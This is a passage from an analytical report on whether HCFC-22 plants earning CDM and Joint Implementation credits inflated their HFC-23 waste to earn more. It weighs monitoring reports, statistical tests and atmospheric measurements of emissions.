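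The credits issued to project 0306 fit the same pattern. UNFCCC records for the crediting year that began on 22 December 2010 show 4,013,175 credits for the first 94 days, 3,864,305 for the next three months, 2,559,448 for the three months after that, and none for the rest of the year. The total is 10,436,928. The maximum, which is the production cap times the cut-off ratio times 11,700, is 10,438,684, and the small difference is about what one would expect from the incinerator's own emissions. So the plant lost practically no credits to a low ratio, even in the year after Carbon Market Watch's complaint. We can't tell from the credits how far above the cut-off it ran, because waste above that level earned nothing.

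By contrast, the ratio at projects 0001, 0003 and 0115 was sometimes above the cut-off and sometimes below it. Carbon Market Watch suggested that these operators were unaware of the incentive or did not want to produce extra waste for money. Project 0115 also stayed below its production cap, which fits either explanation. Project 0807 stayed below its cap too, but it was one of the eleven that kept their ratios just above the cut-off. Its operator may have been able to control the ratio but not to sell or make more HCFC-22.

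At project 0449, the ratio was below the cut-off in the first monitoring report and above it in all later ones. Carbon Market Watch asked whether the operators had started with an efficient process, noticed it was losing them credits, and deliberately raised the ratio. The rise is interesting because a plant should produce less waste as its operators learn to run it better. But if a plant has one low report out of eight, say, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will be the first, so one such case among seventeen plants is not surprising. Reactor logs from the weeks between the first two reports would be better evidence, because they could show whether the operators had changed the conditions.

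The remaining two projects, 0151 and 1105, had ratios above their cut-offs while they could earn credits and well below them when they could not.

### What a lower ratio would have cost

At its production cap of 30,979 tonnes, project 0306 generated 892 tonnes of creditable HFC-23 a year with a waste ratio of 2.88%. With a ratio of 1.1%, it would have generated 341 tonnes. The extra 551 tonnes equal about 6.5 million credits a year, worth €39 million at €6 a credit, or €13.5 million after China's 65% tax. Lowering the ratio to 1.1% would have saved enough chloroform to make about 680 more tonnes of HCFC-22, worth around €1.1 million. The plant's equipment may not have been able to reach 1.1%, but even a modest improvement would have lost the plant money.

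By the same figures, an operator has reason to aim slightly above the cut-off, because falling below it loses more than ten times as much money as exceeding it by the same amount. Project 0306 would lose about 36,000 credits a year, worth €76,000 after tax, for each hundredth of a percentage point below the cut-off. Each hundredth above it would waste chloroform that could have made about €6,000 worth of HCFC-22. The better an operator can control the process, the smaller the safety margin needs to be.

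### Could it have happened by chance?

Carbon Market Watch wrote that it would be "statistically very unlikely" for all these plants to have run just above their cut-offs by chance, but it gave no calculation. The tests below do not come from Carbon Market Watch or the other published analyses.

Being above the cut-off is less remarkable than it sounds. For most purposes the cut-off was the lowest of three yearly ratios, and a plant will usually do worse than its best year. Suppose that yearly ratios go up and down at random without any trend, so that each year is equally likely to be the lowest. A fourth year then has a one-in-four chance of being lower than the first three, and a three-in-four chance of being above the cut-off. For *m* later years, the lowest of all 3 + *m* years must be one of the original three, so

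P(all *m* later years are above the cut-off) = 3 / (3 + *m*)

The probability that a plant stays above its cut-off throughout by chance is 60% over two later years and 50% over three. Most of the plants had completed only two or three crediting years by February 2010. Over two years, chance alone would keep about ten of the seventeen plants above their cut-offs, and Carbon Market Watch's count of eleven is close to that. Adding projects 0151 and 1105, for the periods when they could earn credits, brings the count to thirteen, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is still about 13%.

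Some of the assumptions overstate the chance that a plant would stay above the cut-off without gaming, and others understate it. Carbon Market Watch looked at individual monitoring reports, which cover only weeks or months. If a plant's ratio varied independently from one report to the next, it would be much less likely to stay above the cut-off in all of them. Ratios were also falling on average, which makes it harder to stay above an old minimum. Munnings and colleagues give 3.2% for 2002 and 2.83% for 2012 at the twelve plants they studied. But a plant whose best year was above 3% got a cut-off of 3%, so its ratio could fall below its previous minimum and still be above the cut-off.

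How close the plants stayed to their cut-offs is much more informative. Take project 0232, whose two lowest historical ratios were 2.37% and 2.47%. Under the same assumption of random years, the chance that the next *m* years all fall between those two figures is

P(all *m* later years lie between the lowest and second-lowest) = 6 / [(*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)(*m* + 3)]

The probability of this happening by chance is one in ten for two later years and one in twenty for three. A single plant would prove little, but if eleven of seventeen independent plants did it over two years, the odds against chance would be more than ten million to one. To apply the test, an analyst would need every plant's later yearly ratios, and would have to treat plants with a 3% cut-off separately because 3% was not their lowest yearly ratio.

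### Testing whether ratios became steadier

Carbon Market Watch's argument also relies on ratios having varied more before crediting. The standard way to check this is an F test, which compares two variances:

1. For each plant, calculate the variance of its yearly ratios in the historical period, and again for the crediting years. Leave out any period when the plant could earn no credits.
2. Average the historical variances across plants, weighting each by its number of years minus one. Do the same for the crediting years.
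3. Divide the historical figure by the later one.
4. Compare the result with the F distribution, which shows how large a ratio would be likely if the true variance had not changed.

One plant has too few years of data to test reliably whether its waste ratio varied less during crediting. Project 0232's three historical ratios have a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. With three crediting years to compare, the standard deviation in those years would have to be below about 0.025 points for the drop to be significant at the 5% level.

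Pooling the plants makes a much smaller fall in variance detectable. With three historical years and two crediting years from each of the seventeen plants, the variance would have to fall by a factor of about 2.1, or the standard deviation by roughly a third. The analyst should include all seventeen plants, because Carbon Market Watch picked out the eleven for ratios that looked steady, and a test on those alone would almost certainly find them steady.

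The F test assumes that the ratios follow a normal distribution, and three values per plant are too few to check this. A permutation test avoids the assumption. It repeatedly shuffles each plant's years at random between the two periods and counts how often the variance falls by as much as it did in the real data. Both tests need yearly averages throughout, because figures for shorter periods vary more.

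The available comparison across plants is weak evidence that operators held their waste ratios steady. In *HFC-23 (CHF3) emission trend response to HCFC-22 (CHClF2) production*, Miller, Rigby and colleagues (2010) calculated ratios from the monitoring reports of seventeen plants. The yearly standard deviation was between 9.4% and 13.7% of the average, compared with 19% in Wara's baseline data. But the two sets of plants differ, and Miller and colleagues left out one plant because its ratios were so low, which reduces the measured spread. The figures also mix differences between plants with changes at each plant, and only the changes are relevant here.

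### Better measurement

Ratios could have looked steadier simply because plants began to measure them properly. The Chinese plants' historical ratios came from a fluorine balance, which counted any fluorine not otherwise accounted for as HFC-23. After joining the CDM, the plants measured the HFC-23 directly.

Raw-material records for project 0306, which the UNFCCC published, show how uncertain a fluorine balance can be. In 2004 the plant used 16,465 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to make 30,979 tonnes of HCFC-22, or 0.531 tonnes per tonne of HCFC-22. Producing a tonne of HCFC-22 chemically requires 0.463 tonnes. At a waste ratio of 2.88%, HFC-23 accounts for another 0.025 tonnes. The remaining 0.044 tonnes went elsewhere, nearly twice as much as ended up in the HFC-23. A 1% error in the hydrogen fluoride figure would change the calculated waste ratio by about 0.6 percentage points.

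Monthly figures were even less reliable. On one of the plant's two production lines, hydrogen fluoride use in 2002 varied between 0.522 and 0.575 tonnes per tonne of HCFC-22. If HFC-23 had caused all of that variation, the waste ratio would have changed by more than six percentage points within a year, which is not plausible. Much of the historical variation at such plants may therefore have been measurement error, and a fall in variance would then be weak evidence of how operators ran the process.

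Because the calculation was so loose, owners could also choose convenient assumptions when they worked out their historical ratios, although none of the critics accused a plant of doing so. Projects 1105, 0232 and 0151 reported ratios well below 3%, which reduced their credits.

Better measurement does not explain why ratios settled close to the cut-off, and it did not always make them steady. Projects 0001, 0003 and 0115 also had to measure their waste for the CDM, but their ratios still fluctuated.

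### Steadier operation

Some of the early variation in the waste ratio was probably real, because the ratio depends on how hard a plant is running. Project 0306 started production in 2001, and its monthly output rose from 708 tonnes in January 2002 to 3,076 tonnes in December 2004, with large swings in between, so its ratio should have been unstable. By 2007 the plant was running near full capacity, and a steadier ratio would be expected with or without credits. An analyst could check this by comparing months with similar output before and after crediting began.

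Catalysts are a less likely reason for steady ratios, because the waste ratio should drift as a catalyst ages and then jump when the plant replaces it. If the ratio stays flat for years, either the effect is small or the operator is adjusting other conditions to compensate. Maintenance records would show when each plant changed its catalyst, and a plant that held its ratio constant through several changes was probably controlling it deliberately.

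Better process control is harder to rule out as an explanation. A well-run plant should be able to repeat its best past performance, which for many plants was the cut-off. Such a plant would run close to its cut-off even without credits to earn. Production caps pose a similar problem because they were close to some plants' physical limits.

Plants whose lowest historical ratio was above 3% are useful for detecting gaming because their cut-off was set at 3%, below anything they had achieved. The CDM Executive Board chose that figure when, according to Wara, it had data from only two plants, and the figure did not reflect what other plants could achieve. Better control might bring a plant down from 4% to 3.4% or 2.6%, but there is no technical reason for several different plants to stop just above 3%. The Board's summary reports that most plants converged towards 3% and rarely went below their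 cut-offs. It does not separate plants with a 3% cut-off from those with lower ones, which would be the most useful comparison.

According to the summary, credit revenue was a strong disincentive to reduce waste further, and Carbon Market Watch's allegations were correct for the cases it described, although some other plants behaved in the opposite way.

### Choosing among several measurements

The gas that flows to the incinerator is not pure HFC-23. According to project 0306's design document on the UNFCCC website, the mass of HFC-23 is the mass of gas passing through the flow meters multiplied by its purity, which the plant measured by gas chromatography. The rules gave operators little choice over which flow readings to use, but the CDM panel's warning about picking among several measurements applied to purity.

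Reporting the highest of several purity readings could lift a plant's reported waste ratio from just below its cut-off to just above it. Suppose repeated readings have a standard deviation of 1% of their average. An operator who takes five and reports the highest will overstate the amount of HFC-23 by about 1.2% on average, turning a true ratio of 2.85% into 2.88%. At project 0306's production cap, the difference is about 120,000 credits a year, worth far more than the extra laboratory tests would cost.

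This kind of false reporting probably has a small effect. Readings would have to be 44% too high to make a plant that ran at 2% look as if it ran at 2.88%. Selective measurement could therefore explain why plants landed just above their cut-offs instead of just below, but could hardly explain why they were in that range at all.

An analyst could check this by recalculating each plant's ratio from the flow-meter readings, using its average purity over a whole year instead of the monthly results. If the ratios still stayed just above the cut-off, the plant really was generating that much gas. If they fell on both sides of the cut-off, and the reported purity tended to be high in the months when the flow was low, the operator had probably been choosing among samples. The laboratory's records would settle the question if they still included the results the plant did not report.

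## How plants behaved when the reward changed

A plant may run just above its cut-off ratio to earn credits, or because it cannot get the ratio much lower. Its figures would look the same in either case while the credits last, but should differ once they stop. If the plant cannot do much better, its ratio should stay about the same, whereas an operator who was keeping the ratio up for the money can let it fall and save raw materials.

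A production cap limited how much HCFC-22 counted towards a plant's credits each crediting year. Once a plant reached the cap, its waste ratio had no effect on its credits until the next year began. Comparing the plant with itself before and after that point removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between plants, such as reactor design, ownership and measuring equipment. It does not remove seasonal effects, because the weeks after the cap is reached always come at the end of the crediting year and so tend to fall in the same season.

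### Two plants that had used up their caps

Out of 162 monitoring reports, Carbon Market Watch found two that covered a period in which the plant could earn nothing because it had reached its cap. They came from project 0151, the Quimobásicos plant in Mexico, and project 1105, the Changshu Haike plant in China. At both plants, the waste ratio fell from above the cut-off (2.44% at project 0151 and 1.64% at project 1105) to well below it. The CDM Meth Panel reported that project 1105 averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009.

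The credits issued to project 1105 confirm the timing. UNFCCC's *Changshu Haike HFC 23 Decomposition Project* lists 1,093,047 credits for May and June 2008 and 2,380,535 for July to November. The total is within 700 credits of the most the plant could earn in a year. The UNFCCC page lists none for the next five months. Credits became available again on 1 May 2009, and the ratio went back above the cut-off.

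A lasting improvement in the process could explain why the ratio fell, but not why it rose again five months later. A change in measurement could also explain only the fall. The CDM approved a revised monitoring plan for the plant on 7 November 2008, three weeks before the unpaid period began, but if the new method had lowered the readings, they should have stayed low after May.

The 1.1% is also far below the 1.64% to 1.87% that the plant reported for 2002 to 2004, when it couldn't earn credits either, so the loss of the reward cannot explain the figure by itself. If the figure is right, the plant had become much better at avoiding waste since 2004 but used that ability only when waste stopped earning credits. It may well have had the expertise, because the French chemical company Arkema had originally owned and run the plant and still held a stake, as the Environmental Investigation Agency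 noted in a reply to the World Bank posted on Carbon Market Watch's website.

The agency also said the plant had received around twice as many credits as it would have with an optimised process, but that estimate is too high. Waste above 1.64% earned no credits, so running at 1.1% all year would have reduced the plant's credits from about 3.47 million to 2.33 million, a cut of one third rather than half.

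### What normal output rules out

The panel noted that project 1105's HCFC-22 production from December to April was in its typical range. This rules out one innocent explanation, that the ratio fell only because the plant slowed down after reaching its cap. The plant made at least 18,106.5 tonnes in the 214 days to 30 November, or about 85 tonnes a day. At that pace it would have made another 12,800 tonnes by the end of April, so the 1.1% ratio is not the result of a few unusual days.

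A new catalyst could also change the ratio while output stayed normal. But the ratio improved around the time the credits ran out and worsened again around the time they came back, and both matches in timing would have to be coincidences.

Venting is a more serious alternative. AM0001 did not require plants to destroy all their HFC-23, and Carbon Market Watch wrote in a follow-up note that some plants, which it did not name, seemed to burn only the part that earned credits and release the rest. Project 1105's design document, on the UNFCCC website, defines the measured quantity as the HFC-23 supplied to the destruction process. If the operator released gas before it reached the meter, the recorded ratio would fall even though the reactor ran as before.

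To make a true ratio of 1.64% look like 1.1%, the plant would have had to release a third of its HFC-23, or about 69 tonnes over the five months. This would have saved only about $65,000, based on Carbon Market Watch's figure of roughly $0.08 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent for the running cost of destruction. By contrast, generating 69 tonnes less would have saved enough chloroform to make around €138,000 worth of HCFC-22. But the operator might have released the gas for another reason, such as shutting the incinerator for maintenance during months when it earned nothing.

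If the plant really generated less waste gas in the months when it could not earn credits, it had been generating extra waste for credits during the rest of the year. If it vented the gas in those months instead, the credits it had already earned may have been for waste it would have made anyway, and the harm came from the venting. Records of the incinerator's fuel use and operating hours could show which happened.

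### No change at project 0306

At Project 0306, by contrast, the waste ratio was practically the same whether or not the plant was claiming credits. The World Bank's *Analysis of HCFC-22 Production and Ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22* covers two periods in which the plant claimed none, from 26 September to 21 December in both 2007 and 2009. The ratio was 2.89% in the first and 2.90% in the second, against a cut-off of 2.88%. When the plant was earning credits, the ratio was 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in each of the next three years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The World Bank had a stake in the plant's credits, but it took the ratios from public documents that anyone could check.

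The plant's earlier figures weaken the simplest interpretation, which is that it naturally ran at about 2.9%. Its cut-off was the ratio that the better of its two production lines achieved in 2004. Its design document, which the agency quotes, predicted that the project would probably destroy more HFC-23 than it could claim, because past ratios had been higher than 2.88%. Yet once crediting began, the whole plant ran within about 0.02 percentage points of that figure.

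The operator may also have had too little to gain from changing the settings for twelve weeks. At its 2009 rate, the plant made about 9,600 tonnes of HCFC-22 in that time. Lowering the ratio by half a percentage point would have avoided 48 tonnes of HFC-23 and saved enough chloroform to make less than €100,000 worth of HCFC-22. If the plant had then failed to return to its old ratio, staying 0.02 percentage points below the cut-off would have cost it more than that in a year's credits. A cautious operator could therefore have left the settings alone even if it had originally chosen them for the credits.

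So a ratio that stays the same when the credits stop is weaker evidence than one that falls. The fall at project 1105, if real, shows that the plant could run with less waste, but the plant at project 0306 may also have been able to, despite its steady ratio.

### Why the counts differ

The two unpaid periods that Carbon Market Watch counted do not include either of the World Bank's two. The later of the World Bank's periods is missing because Carbon Market Watch's data ended on 10 February 2010, and UNFCCC records show that the CDM did not finish processing project 0306's claim for late 2009 until 29 November 2010.

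The omission of the 2007 period is harder to explain, because that period ended more than two years before the data did. Carbon Market Watch included only monitoring reports for which the CDM had issued credits, and a plant with nothing to claim might not have asked for a decision promptly. But the group did include project 1105's report, which also earned nothing, so the omission remains unexplained. It matters because the missing period was evidence against the group's argument. The World Bank, in contrast, understated the group's evidence when it wrote that the request cited one project whose ratio had dropped, since the request cited two.

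Across all four periods, the ratio fell once at each of two plants and stayed the same twice at a third. Later periods could have provided more evidence, but by then operators knew that outsiders were studying their ratios, and some may have changed their behaviour for that reason. Project 0306 also earned no credits in the last twelve weeks of its 2011 crediting year, according to UNFCCC. Project 1105 earned only 239,694 credits between November 2010 and April 2011, about two weeks' worth at its previous pace, so nearly all of that period was unpaid.

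Other plants also made some HCFC-22 that earned no credits. The panel counted six that produced more than their caps. Their monitoring reports combined credited and uncredited production, but an analyst could have separated the two with daily figures.

### One unusual period among *n*

A permutation test shows how much a single low period can prove. Suppose a plant has *n* monitoring periods, and one of them is unpaid:

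1. Assume that the credits had no effect on the waste ratio. The unpaid period is then no more likely than any other to have the lowest ratio.
2. Calculate how far the ratio in the unpaid period is below the average of the others.
3. Repeat the calculation *n* times, treating each period in turn as if it were the unpaid one.
4. Count how many of the *n* results are at least as large as the real one, and divide by *n*.

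If the unpaid period has the lowest ratio, the result is

p = 1 / *n*

However large the fall, the test cannot give a probability below one divided by the number of monitoring periods. Project 1105 had only five or six periods when Carbon Market Watch compiled its evidence, so the probability of the unpaid one being lowest by chance is 17% to 20%. Project 0151 had at least seven, counting the six paid periods in UNFCCC's *Quimobásicos HFC Recovery and Decomposition Project* and its companion records, so its probability is at most 14%. Neither result would normally count as significant.

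The two plants together give stronger evidence than either alone. If they are independent, the probability that both unpaid periods would be the lowest is at most 1 in 35, or about 3%. More unpaid periods at the same plant would also strengthen the evidence a great deal. If *k* of a plant's *n* periods are unpaid, the smallest possible probability is one divided by the number of ways to choose *k* periods from *n*. Project 1105 had ten periods by April 2011, two of them wholly or almost wholly unpaid. If those two had the lowest ratios, the probability would be 1 in 45 from that plant alone.

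The test assumes that the periods are interchangeable, which is doubtful here. Project 0151's paid periods ranged from 16 to 93 days, according to UNFCCC records, and shorter periods are more likely to have extreme ratios. Conditions at a plant also tend to persist from one period to the next. Because unpaid periods come at the end of the crediting year, the test can't separate the effect of the credits from the effect of the season. With daily data, an analyst could compare the ratio just before and just after each date the credits ran out or returned.

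### How far two plants can stand for nineteen

A low probability in this test would mean only that the credits affected the ratio at one or more plants. It would not show how common the behaviour was, which is why project 0306 matters. If the three plants were a random sample of the nineteen, and two had responded to the reward while one had not, the 95% confidence interval for the number of plants that responded would run from three to eighteen.

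The sample also wasn't random, because a waste ratio for an unpaid period could be measured only at plants that reached their cap well before the end of their crediting year and then kept producing. The evidence from projects 0151 and 1105 supports the view that the other plants ran just above their cut-offs to earn the credits, but it cannot establish this for any of them.

### Russian plants after the limits went

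The opposite change happened in Russia, where plants suddenly became able to earn credits for unlimited waste. These plants belonged to Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's crediting scheme for projects in industrialised countries. Lambert Schneider, who had earlier analysed the CDM plants, and Anja Kollmuss published a study of the Russian plants in 2015. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes that study's findings as part of a wider review of the scheme.

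The study covered three projects at two sites. Both sites made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes as waste during production. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a kilogram of SF6 counted as 23,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about twice as much as a kilogram of HFC-23. The study treated the production of each gas at each site as a separate plant, for a total of four.

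Two of the projects began with the limits in AM0001. In June 2011, they switched to a new calculation without those limits and backdated it to January 2010. Credits were then trading at more than €10, so each kilogram of HFC-23 above the old limit, which had previously earned nothing, now earned more than €117. Each extra kilogram of SF6 earned more than €239. The third project, which the operator developed in 2011 and 2012, never had any limits and claimed credits back to January 2008.

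| Plant | Waste gas | Limits on credited waste | Change in waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCKK Polymer | HFC-23 | Dropped in June 2011 | Rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 |
| KCKK Polymer | SF6 | Dropped in June 2011 | Rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 |
| HaloPolymer Perm | HFC-23 | Dropped in June 2011 | Rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 |
| HaloPolymer Perm | SF6 | Never applied | 16.9% of SF6 output in 2008–2010, up from 2% |

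At the first three plants, waste rose above every previously recorded level and the projects' forecasts, and it stayed high. The percentages for the fourth plant come from Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without limits.

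### Could something else have caused the rise?

Higher demand is an unlikely cause, because most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, while output changed much less. A worn catalyst or a faulty reactor could raise the waste ratio at one plant, but would not explain a jump in two gases at two sites in the same quarter. A temporary fault also would not have kept waste high afterwards.

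However, the plants are not independent cases. KCKK Polymer later became HaloPolymer Kirovo-Chepetsk, so both sites ended up under the HaloPolymer name, and a single management decision could have affected all the plants. This weakens any formal test based on the date. Quarterly data for 2008 to 2012 contain 19 quarter-to-quarter changes, so the chance that a plant's largest change would fall in the second quarter of 2011 is 1 in 19. The chance that this would happen at three independent plants is 1 in 6,859. If one manager ran all three, the chance would be much closer to 1 in 19.

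The operators also removed the limits, according to *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015). They could do this because Russia approved its own projects. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that host countries issued 97% of the scheme's credits without international oversight. An operator who expected more waste for another reason would also have wanted the limits removed, but that reason would have had to apply to both gases at once, and none of the published accounts suggests one.

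It is less certain that the extra waste physically existed. Kollmuss and colleagues found that the two older projects sometimes reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, which is impossible over time unless they had gas in storage. The projects also reported negative leaks, which are impossible. From 2012, the project at Perm stopped reporting how much HFC-23 it generated. Its report for January to March 2011, the last quarter before the jump, is missing from the public registry, as are both projects' reports for 2008 and 2009.

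The plants had also changed their account of whether they burned HFC-23 before the projects began. In their original design documents, they reported that they had already been burning some. In 2011 they declared this inaccurate and said that they had burned none, which raised the number of credits they could claim. A different accredited firm confirmed each version.

The SF6 figures from Perm are especially hard to interpret. The operator did not develop the project until 2011, so credits could have influenced production in 2008 only if the operator already expected them. Otherwise the high waste had another cause, or someone overstated it later, when the value of each tonne was known. Russia's national inventory shows SF6 emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007, while the two SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year from 2008. The inventory does not show whether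 the plants made extra SF6 and burned it or reported SF6 that never existed, since either could produce that gap.

The timing at the other three plants fits strategic operation somewhat better than false reporting. The new calculation applied from January 2010, so an operator who was rewriting old figures could have raised them from that date, but the jump came more than a year later. False reporting could still have begun in 2011. Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*.

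The size of the Russian increase is weak evidence for the size of any effect in China or Mexico because, as Munnings and colleagues point out, the Russian projects used significantly different rules. CDM plants kept their cut-off ratios throughout, so their operators never had a reason to exceed those ratios by much.

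## Checks against measurements of the atmosphere

The evidence on output and waste ratios comes from figures the plants reported themselves. Air samples can provide a check on these figures without the plants' cooperation, and power meters might do the same for data centres. HFC-23 lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere, so most of what plants have released is still there. It spreads around the globe, so instruments far from any factory can measure how fast it is building up.

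### From air samples to emissions

Most of the measurements come from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. They belong to a research network called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. Miller and colleagues explain that an instrument at each station collects two litres of air about every two hours, concentrates the trace gases at low temperature, and measures the HFC-23 with a mass spectrometer. For the years before 2007, they relied on air that the Tasmanian station has stored in cylinders since 1978.

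A simple calculation turns these measurements into emissions:

Emissions = 12.4 × (yearly rise in concentration + concentration ÷ lifetime)

The result is in thousands of tonnes a year. Concentrations are in parts per trillion, and adding about 12.4 thousand tonnes of HFC-23 raises the global average by one part per trillion. The second term in the brackets accounts for the gas that breaks down each year.

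*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), written for the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, gives an atmospheric HFC-23 concentration of 36.8 parts per trillion for 2023 and a rise of 0.97 parts per trillion that year. Emissions of 12.0 thousand tonnes would account for the rise, and another 2.0 thousand tonnes would replace the HFC-23 that broke down in the atmosphere, for a total of 14.0 thousand tonnes. The report's fuller calculation gives 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes.

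The fuller calculation uses a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes, with three layers in each of four latitude bands. The model simulates how air moves between the boxes, and researchers adjust a starting estimate of emissions until the simulated concentrations match the measured ones. Miller and colleagues based their starting estimate partly on governments' production figures and the CDM plants' monitoring reports. Their results are therefore not completely independent of what plants report, although the measurements can move the results far from the starting estimate. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, relied much less on reports, assuming only that emissions would probably not change by much more than 2,700 tonnes from one year to the next.

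The atmospheric measurements can also be wrong. Some air pumps contained parts made of Viton, a fluorinated rubber that gives off HFC-23. According to Miller and colleagues, contaminated samples from Tasmania had probably raised an earlier set of emission estimates for 1998 to 2002 by 10 to 30%. Satellite measurements now provide a separate check, and show an average rise in HFC-23 of 1.03 parts per trillion a year between 2012 and 2024, compared with 1.07 at the ground stations.

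### The waste ratio outside the CDM

Plants outside the CDM published no figures, so Montzka, Kuijpers and colleagues (2010), in *Recent increases in global HFC-23 emissions*, estimated their waste ratio by subtraction:

w = (global emissions − industrialised countries' reported emissions) / (developing countries' HCFC-22 output − CDM plants' HCFC-22 output)

Global HFC-23 emissions, estimated from air samples, were 13.5 ± 2 thousand tonnes a year for 2006 to 2008. Industrialised countries reported about 2.7 thousand tonnes, which leaves 10.8 thousand for developing countries. If CDM plants released nothing, all of that came from plants outside the scheme, which made about 57% of developing countries' HCFC-22 in 2007. On that assumption, the estimated HFC-23 emissions from those plants were 3.7% of their HCFC-22 production by mass, which implies that they made roughly 290 thousand tonnes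 of HCFC-22 a year.

If plants with no credits to earn had a ratio of 3.7%, the CDM plants' ratios of about 3% hardly looked inflated. Carbon Market Watch found the 3.7% figure surprising, because the plants outside the scheme were generally newer and should have been less wasteful. It also pointed out that the same method gave only 2.9% for 2000 to 2005, and saw no clear reason for the increase.

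Montzka and Kuijpers's team gave the ratio an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, which seems too small, because an error of 2,000 tonnes in global emissions would by itself change the ratio by about 0.7 points. The difference between 3.7% and the CDM plants' 2.9% is therefore not much larger than the uncertainty.

### A correction that was circular

Carbon Market Watch recalculated the ratio using lower emission figures from Miller and colleagues: 10,300 tonnes for 2007 and 10,100 tonnes for 2008. The ratio fell to 2.86%, about the same as inside the scheme.

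But those two figures match the wrong column in Miller and colleagues' paper, which gives totals the team calculated from reports to compare with the air samples. The calculation assumed that all plants in developing countries had the same average waste ratio as the CDM plants, 2.93% in 2007 and 2.92% in 2008. Running the subtraction on those totals roughly returns the assumed ratio, so the 2.86% is not evidence about plants outside the scheme.

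The team's estimates from air samples were 15.0 thousand tonnes for 2006, 11.0 for 2007 and 12.0 for 2008. The average of the three, 12.7, gives a ratio of about 3.4%. Taken separately, 2007 gives about 3.0% and 2008 about 3.8%. The true average ratio across so many plants is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so most of the difference is probably error.

The other inputs were weak too:

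- **Venting at CDM plants.** If CDM plants released gas that earned no credits, as some seemed to, the subtraction blames it on plants outside the scheme. Each thousand tonnes vented would raise the calculated ratio by about 0.34 points. CDM plants would have had to vent about 2.3 thousand tonnes a year, a third of what they reported destroying in 2007 and 2008, to turn a true 2.9% into 3.7%.
- **Stored gas.** Chinese plants had kept HFC-23 in tanks, hoping to earn credits for burning it later. Around 2006 to 2008 it became clear that stored gas would not qualify. If the plants then released it, emissions would have risen for a few years without any change in waste ratios. Carbon Market Watch called this speculative, and nobody knew how much gas the tanks had held.
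- **Inconsistent production data.** For 2008, Carbon Market Watch put developing countries' HCFC-22 output at 542 thousand tonnes, while Miller and colleagues used 501. After subtracting the 256 thousand tonnes that CDM plants made, the higher figure leaves 17% more output outside the scheme. It would lower the 2008 ratio from 3.8% to 3.2%.
- **Industrialised countries' reports.** Some of these countries may have calculated their emissions from a default waste ratio of 4%, which was probably too high. This error would work the other way, making the ratio outside the scheme look too low.

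Carbon Market Watch accepted the method but thought the inputs were too uncertain to determine the ratio outside the scheme, which seems right. The plausible range is about 3% to nearly 4%, so the subtraction gives little support to the idea that CDM plants were unusually wasteful, but it cannot rule it out.

### Did the CDM plants burn the gas?

Air samples are much better evidence that CDM plants destroyed most of the HFC-23 they were paid to destroy. According to Miller and colleagues, the amount these plants reported keeping out of the air rose from 1,400 tonnes in 2006 to about 8,000 tonnes in 2009. Measured global emissions fell from 15,000 to 8,600 tonnes over the same years.

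The plants reported keeping 7.3 thousand tonnes out of the air in 2008, and the reports implied global emissions of 10.1 thousand tonnes. If the plants had secretly vented all 7.3, emissions should have been about 17.4. Air samples gave 12.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.7. The 1.9 above the reported figure could include some undeclared venting, but could equally come from errors in production figures or waste ratios. Errors in opposite directions could also have cancelled out, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

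From 1995 to 2014, HFC-23 emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes a year, according to the 2025 report by Montzka and colleagues. False reporting at a single plant could still have gone unnoticed, because Project 0306, one of the larger plants, could earn credits on 892 tonnes a year, about the same as the uncertainty in global emissions for 2009.

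### Declared destruction after the credits ended

The amount of HFC-23 that plants reported destroying under the CDM fell to zero by the end of 2014. If the plants had all gone back to venting, as the reports implied, global emissions that year should have been about 20.8 thousand tonnes. Stanley and colleagues measured 14.5 thousand tonnes, and they suggest that operators had switched off only some of their incinerators. This is one of the few signs of what plants did without credits.

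The discrepancy then reversed. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and in October 2016 India ordered its plants to burn all their HFC-23. China's reports and India's order implied that global emissions would fall to 2.4 thousand tonnes in 2017. Air samples instead indicated emissions of about 14.9 thousand tonnes that year and 15.9 ± 0.9 thousand tonnes in 2018, the highest level recorded until then.

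Stanley and colleagues also estimated how much HFC-23 developing countries had kept out of the air. From the countries' HCFC-22 output, they calculated what emissions would have been with no destruction, then subtracted the emissions estimated from air samples. The resulting estimate did not rise with declared destruction. It was about 6.3 thousand tonnes in 2014, when the countries declared destroying almost none, and about 4.7 thousand tonnes in 2017, when China and India together declared destroying 17.1 thousand.

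The 2017 gap of 12.5 thousand tonnes is about 18 times its stated uncertainty of 0.7 thousand tonnes, so errors in the air measurements cannot explain it. The waste ratio outside the CDM came from the same kind of data, but the disputed difference there was barely larger than the error.

One rival explanation is that the reductions took place but emissions rose somewhere else. Stanley and colleagues calculate that industrialised countries' emissions would have had to rise by 780% between 2015 and 2017, or India's by 690%. Another possibility is secret HCFC-22 production. Their paper gives the required amount as about 4,250% of the reported world total, but the decimal point seems to be in the wrong place. At a waste ratio of 3%, an extra 12.5 thousand tonnes of HFC-23 would come from about 420 thousand tonnes of HCFC-22, which is 44% of the 947 thousand tonnes countries reported. Hiding that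 much production would still be very difficult, but it is far less implausible than hiding 4,250%.

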